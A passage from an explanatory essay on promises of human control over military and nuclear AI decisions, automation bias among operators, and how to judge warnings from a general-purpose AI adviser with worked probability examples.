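Instead of these safeguards, governments have mostly made the simpler promise that a human will be in control. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

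The statement rules out handing the launch decision to a machine, but it does not limit the use of AI in the sensors and analysis that inform the decision. Neither government gave the other a way to verify the promise. Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, was not part of the statement.

After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American and Chinese accounts differed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same interview, Bessent also said the agreement covered only "major" military actions, a much narrower promise.

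China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and it doesn't mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders may have agreed on more in private, but without a shared text neither side can hold the other to it.

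Thorbecke called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. It is certainly low. People were involved in all the mistaken attacks of 1988, 2003 and 2024, so a promise of human involvement would have prevented none of them.

American weapons policy is more detailed but has a similar gap. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that still has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make this requirement more concrete. Autonomous systems would need fail-safes that allow manual control and ways for people to intervene or terminate an action. They would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon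 would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

These requirements would address several problems in this history. Adequate monitoring data should include whether the IFF is working, which Gettysburg's operators did not know. A repository would help people estimate how often a system is wrong. NORAD kept no record of its computers' false messages until the alarms of June 1980. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to make sure systems work under realistic conditions, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

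The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

A government may also have a motive to abandon human control. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. The effect could be smaller in practice, because a real government might suspect that Russia could switch the system off. The automated threat would be credible because nobody could call it off, even after a false alarm.

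### If the person simply agrees

Critics of these promises argue that a person who defers to the machine adds very little protection. Keating points out that supporters of human control usually have someone like Petrov in mind, who doubted the computer and had reasons to. An operator who approves everything makes the same mistakes as the machine, takes longer to make them, and is then blamed for them.

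Keating also describes a paradox of automation, in which total errors fall but the share due to humans rises. The share would rise even if people were as careful as before. If machine errors fell from 90 a year to 10 while human errors stayed at 10, the human share would rise from 10% to 50%. Skitka's study is better evidence for the critics, because the students in it followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions.

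The objection is correct about an operator who never says no, but not all operators defer to the machine. The West Point cadets, who formed their own view first, followed only about 8% of the wrong advice they received, and Alpha battery's officers used their extra time to check the flight data. The people who design the job can therefore do a lot to reduce deference.

People also vary more than copies of the same software. Officers at all but one of about thirty Soviet command centres recognised that the alert order of the 1970s was a mistake, whereas thirty copies of one program would probably all have made the same choice. Crews with the same training can also make the same errors, as the Patriot crews did, but usually less uniformly.

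The value of human approval also depends on the stakes. Reviewing the machine's output does good when the person stops a wrong action and harm when the person stops a right one. If *p* is the probability that the machine's warning is correct, the review does more good than harm when

(share of wrong actions stopped) / (share of right actions stopped) > (*p* × *M*) / ((1 − *p*) × *F*)

For the ship and the possible friendly jet, with *p* at 80%, the right-hand side is 48. An operator would have to be 48 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one, which is hard to achieve in a few seconds. For the nuclear launch, with *p* at 95%, the right-hand side is only 1.9. Even a mediocre human check is therefore worth having before a nuclear launch, where a mistake would be catastrophic and a wrongful veto would do relatively little harm. In missile defence, people may do more good by deciding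 in advance when the system is allowed to fire on its own.

### Advice from general-purpose AI

The same threshold applies to someone whose AI adviser urges them to evacuate a building, shut down a factory or sell a company's shares. They still need to compare the harm from each mistake, ask what they would lose by waiting, and look for a small, reversible step, but estimating *p* is harder.

A warning system answers one narrow question many times, so its owners can count its mistakes, although the count may be unreliable, as the Patriot figures were. A general adviser may have to answer a question nobody has asked before, such as whether an unfamiliar fault at a particular chemical plant will cause an explosion. There is no record of how often it is right about such questions, and its average score on other questions may be a bad guide. Its stated confidence is useful only if someone has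 compared similar statements with what happened.

Uncertainty about the AI's accuracy can determine whether to act on its warning. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an explosion at 10%, and then the AI warns of one. If the AI is right about such questions 95% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, the warning raises the probability to 68%. If it is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 14%. An engineer who would shut down the plant at 50% cannot decide from the warning alone. It would be better to ask the AI which readings led to its conclusion and then check the gauges, which provide evidence that does not depend on the AI's unknown error rate.

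Asking a second copy of the same model is not an independent check, because both copies had the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they receive the same false information. If the copies disagree, the engineer learns that the answer is unreliable, but their agreement proves little. A different company's model is somewhat better, though it may have learned from many of the same documents. In the case of the Chinese ship, another model reading the analyst's finished report would have been a much weaker check than a person reading the cargo manifest.

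The deadline needs checking too. A missile's speed and distance determine how long a ship's crew can wait, and radar can measure both. But when a general-purpose adviser recommends acting within the hour, that deadline may be as doubtful as the rest of its advice. If the engineer can tell from the gauges that the pressure will stay safe until evening, he or she has time to call someone who knows the plant.
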